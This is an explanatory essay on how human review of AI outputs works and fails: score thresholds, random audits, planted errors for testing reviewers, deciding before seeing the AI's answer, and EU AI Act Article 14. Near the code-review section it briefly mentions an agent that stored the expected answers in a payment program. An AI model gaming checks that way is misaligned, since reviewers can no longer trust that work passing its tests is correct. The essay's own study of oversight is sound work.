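The cost rule requires p to be a real probability, but many systems apply a threshold to whatever score is available. Yorke tested the consequences in *Beyond Accuracy* (November 2026, the third work with that short title), a study of AI in public services. Yorke simulated a simple version of British government guidance that describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, in eight set-ups that differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. The simulation flagged any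 answer scoring below 0.99 for review.

The set-ups were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but the share of answers flagged ranged from 0.9% (about 11 answers) to 41.0% (about 490).

| Set-up | Flagged for review | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

The rule worked fairly well in the default set-up, where the figures imply that only about 45% of the flagged answers were right. When the model reasoned first, nearly every score was close to 1, even for wrong answers, so the rule sent almost nothing to review. This may be partly because the program that extracted the scores could pick up a token that came before the final answer, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But a public body could easily make the same mistake, and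 it wouldn't notice if it looked only at accuracy.

Agreement between set-ups cannot safely replace a score. On 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer, but human coders had given a different one. Some of those questions fit more than one topic, so the human coding may not always be better. Still, a rule that escalated only disagreements would have sent none of the 191 to a person. Yorke simulated the routing without any reviewers, so the study measures who would see which cases, but not how many errors they would catch.

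### Errors that no reviewer sees

If the insurer's model automatically accepts 9,000 claims and is right on 97% of them, the reviewer never sees the 270 it gets wrong.

The usual remedy is a random audit, which is meant to measure the error rate. If the insurer has someone check 1% of the accepted claims, or 90, the sample will include about three of the 270 errors on average, and correcting them is a minor benefit. A sample of 90 is too small to measure the error rate well. It has a 6% chance of including no errors. If it includes three, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9.4%, or about 60 to 850 errors. An audit of 900 claims that found 27 errors would narrow the range to 2.0%–4.3%.

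A clean audit is also less reassuring than it looks. If an auditor finds no errors in n independent cases, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

For 90 claims this is 3.3%, so an audit that finds no errors is compatible with the 270 errors in the example. Lonkar calculates that about 2,995 error-free cases are needed to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. More are needed if the cases aren't independent, for instance if many of the claims rest on reports by the same plumber.

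An audit is less likely to include rare misbehaviour. If one in 1,000 accepted cases involved a breach of the kind a coding agent might commit, the 9,000 accepted cases would contain nine, and a 1% audit would have about a 9% chance of including at least one. An organisation can pool its audits over several months, as long as the model and its set-up stay the same. It can also audit a larger share of the cases where an error would do serious harm, provided it corrects for the oversampling when it estimates the overall rate.

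Gaube and colleagues distinguish between oversight of single outputs as they appear and "systemic" oversight, in which people look at results over many cases and change the system or how staff use it. Audits are systemic oversight. If an audit finds that the model often misreads one exclusion, the insurer can send every claim involving that exclusion to a person, whatever its score.

### Checking the checkers

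An audit depends on the auditor's ability to spot errors, which organisations can test by planting some. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with an AI that rates teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's ratings and reasons, and said how far they agreed with each. The researchers had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its ratings.

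The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the AI's correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. They could tell wrong ratings from right ones reasonably well but were reluctant to object. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. An insurer that planted only glaring errors would therefore overestimate how well its reviewers catch errors. Good planted errors are also hard to make. Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of their original 34 as invalid.

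These rates would distort an audit. Of the 90 audited claims, about 2.7 are wrong and 87.3 are right. Auditors who performed like these experts would flag 1.2 of the wrong ones and 8.7 of the right ones. The insurer would record about ten problems and an error rate of 11%, when the real rate is 3% and only about one of the ten is real. The insurer needs a second opinion on the claims auditors flag and on a sample of those they pass.

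The insurer could plant errors in the reviewer's ordinary list to estimate how many real ones she misses. Planted errors might also keep her alert, as feedback seems to have done in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment. The insurer would have to tell its staff about the practice and remove each planted error before it reached a customer.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One way to protect h is to have the reviewer decide before the model's answer appears. The best-known evidence for this comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which people looked at pictures of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "forcing" designs, in which they had to decide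 first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace, out of about ten.

| | Right, all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| AI shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not make people more accurate overall. Judging from the percentages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% when they saw the suggestion immediately, which cancelled most of the gain from reduced over-reliance. People working without AI did best by a wide margin on the cases the AI got wrong. The researchers pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment provides no separate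 evidence for having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion.

Half of the designs in the "shown at once" group showed uncertainty by adding a sentence that gave the AI's confidence whenever it was low. People did not do significantly better with that sentence than without it.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested deciding first by itself. They asked 298 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from an AI that was wrong about four of them. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest made their own prediction first. Deciding first raised the odds that people would accept a wrong prediction by nearly 60%, a statistically significant increase, though the study's summary mentions only "no evidence" that deciding first reduces over-reliance.

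Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's view. Or some participants may have made the same mistake as the AI and taken its agreement as confirmation. Sharing a mistake is much more likely with two possible answers than with ten, which could help explain why the two experiments had different results. The insurer also has two options, refusing or paying, so its choice is closer to the students' task than to the one about meals. But the finding comes from four cases in an imaginary job, and Spillner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI.

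*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their conclusion, main evidence and confidence before they see a language model's output. It leaves open how this would affect harmful reliance, because accountants could also become more committed to a wrong first estimate. The record is useful either way because it shows how often the accountant and the model make different mistakes. Spillner and colleagues also recommend deciding first, mainly as a way to study a task before choosing the final design.

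The insurer could also keep the reviewer's and the model's judgements permanently separate. *Beyond AI advice* argues for a procedure in which the person and the AI assess each case independently and a person approves the final choice, because people are poor at telling good advice from bad. For example, the insurer could accept the decision on any claim where the reviewer and the model agree, and send the others to a senior adjuster. Reviewer E, from the earlier example, disagreed with the model on 18 of 40 low-score claims. On the other 22, both were right on 15 and wrong on 7, and those seven errors would still go through. If the senior adjuster decided 90% of the 18 correctly, about 31 of the 40 claims would be decided correctly, compared with 28 for E alone.

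### From noticing an error to acting on it

The experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% when the AI's rating was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their rating. But an expert who had already rated a video sensibly was right to keep that rating after seeing a planted error, so the 21% figure is not a sign that experts failed to act.

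The study does show how much depends on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. In that case, the expert's own rating stood. In the insurance office, the model's refusal stands unless the reviewer changes it, so a doubt she doesn't act on has no effect. The insurer could remove this default for low-score claims by leaving the decision blank until she fills it in.

The effort of making a correction also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If accepting a refusal takes one click and overturning it requires a written justification, the insurer should expect reviewers to notice some errors and not correct them.

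Reviewers' stated intentions are more encouraging. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners about reviewing code changes. One question was about a change that was probably fine but had a part the reviewer could not verify in the time available.

| Most likely response | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Block the change until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
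| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Approve it and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

They also relied less on tests when reviewing AI-written code. For human-written code, 41.0% said tests of the risky behaviour most often satisfied them, compared with 23.8% for AI-written code. More than half said they had to reason through the critical cases themselves when the code was AI-written. Doing so would help in reviewing the payment program whose agent had stored the expected answers.

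These statements describe a typical case, and behaviour under a deadline may differ. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was more complex. Rahman and colleagues also cite research on code repositories that found many changes written by agents received no human review.

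An organisation can learn how its own reviewers behave by recording more than their final decisions. Lonkar proposes counting the ambiguous cases each reviewer escalates, as well as the reviewer's hits, misses and false alarms. An insurer, for example, can use that count to notice if reviewers stop escalating cases because senior adjusters are slow to reply or managers discourage it.

### What Article 14 requires

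The high-risk uses listed in the EU's AI Act include pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so Article 14 would probably not cover a model that assesses claims for water damage. The article was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, so organisations should check the consolidated text for the date in force.

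Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the article's term for the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Overseers must also be able to interpret that output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

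Awareness of automation errors may not be enough to make reviewers catch them. In Skitka's flight simulator, teaching students about these errors did not reduce their omission errors. Yorke compared 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that organisations are expected to provide competent reviewers and meaningful intervention, but are left to decide much of the design and testing of review themselves. A public body could therefore train its reviewers well and still use a threshold that sends them fewer than one output in a hundred.
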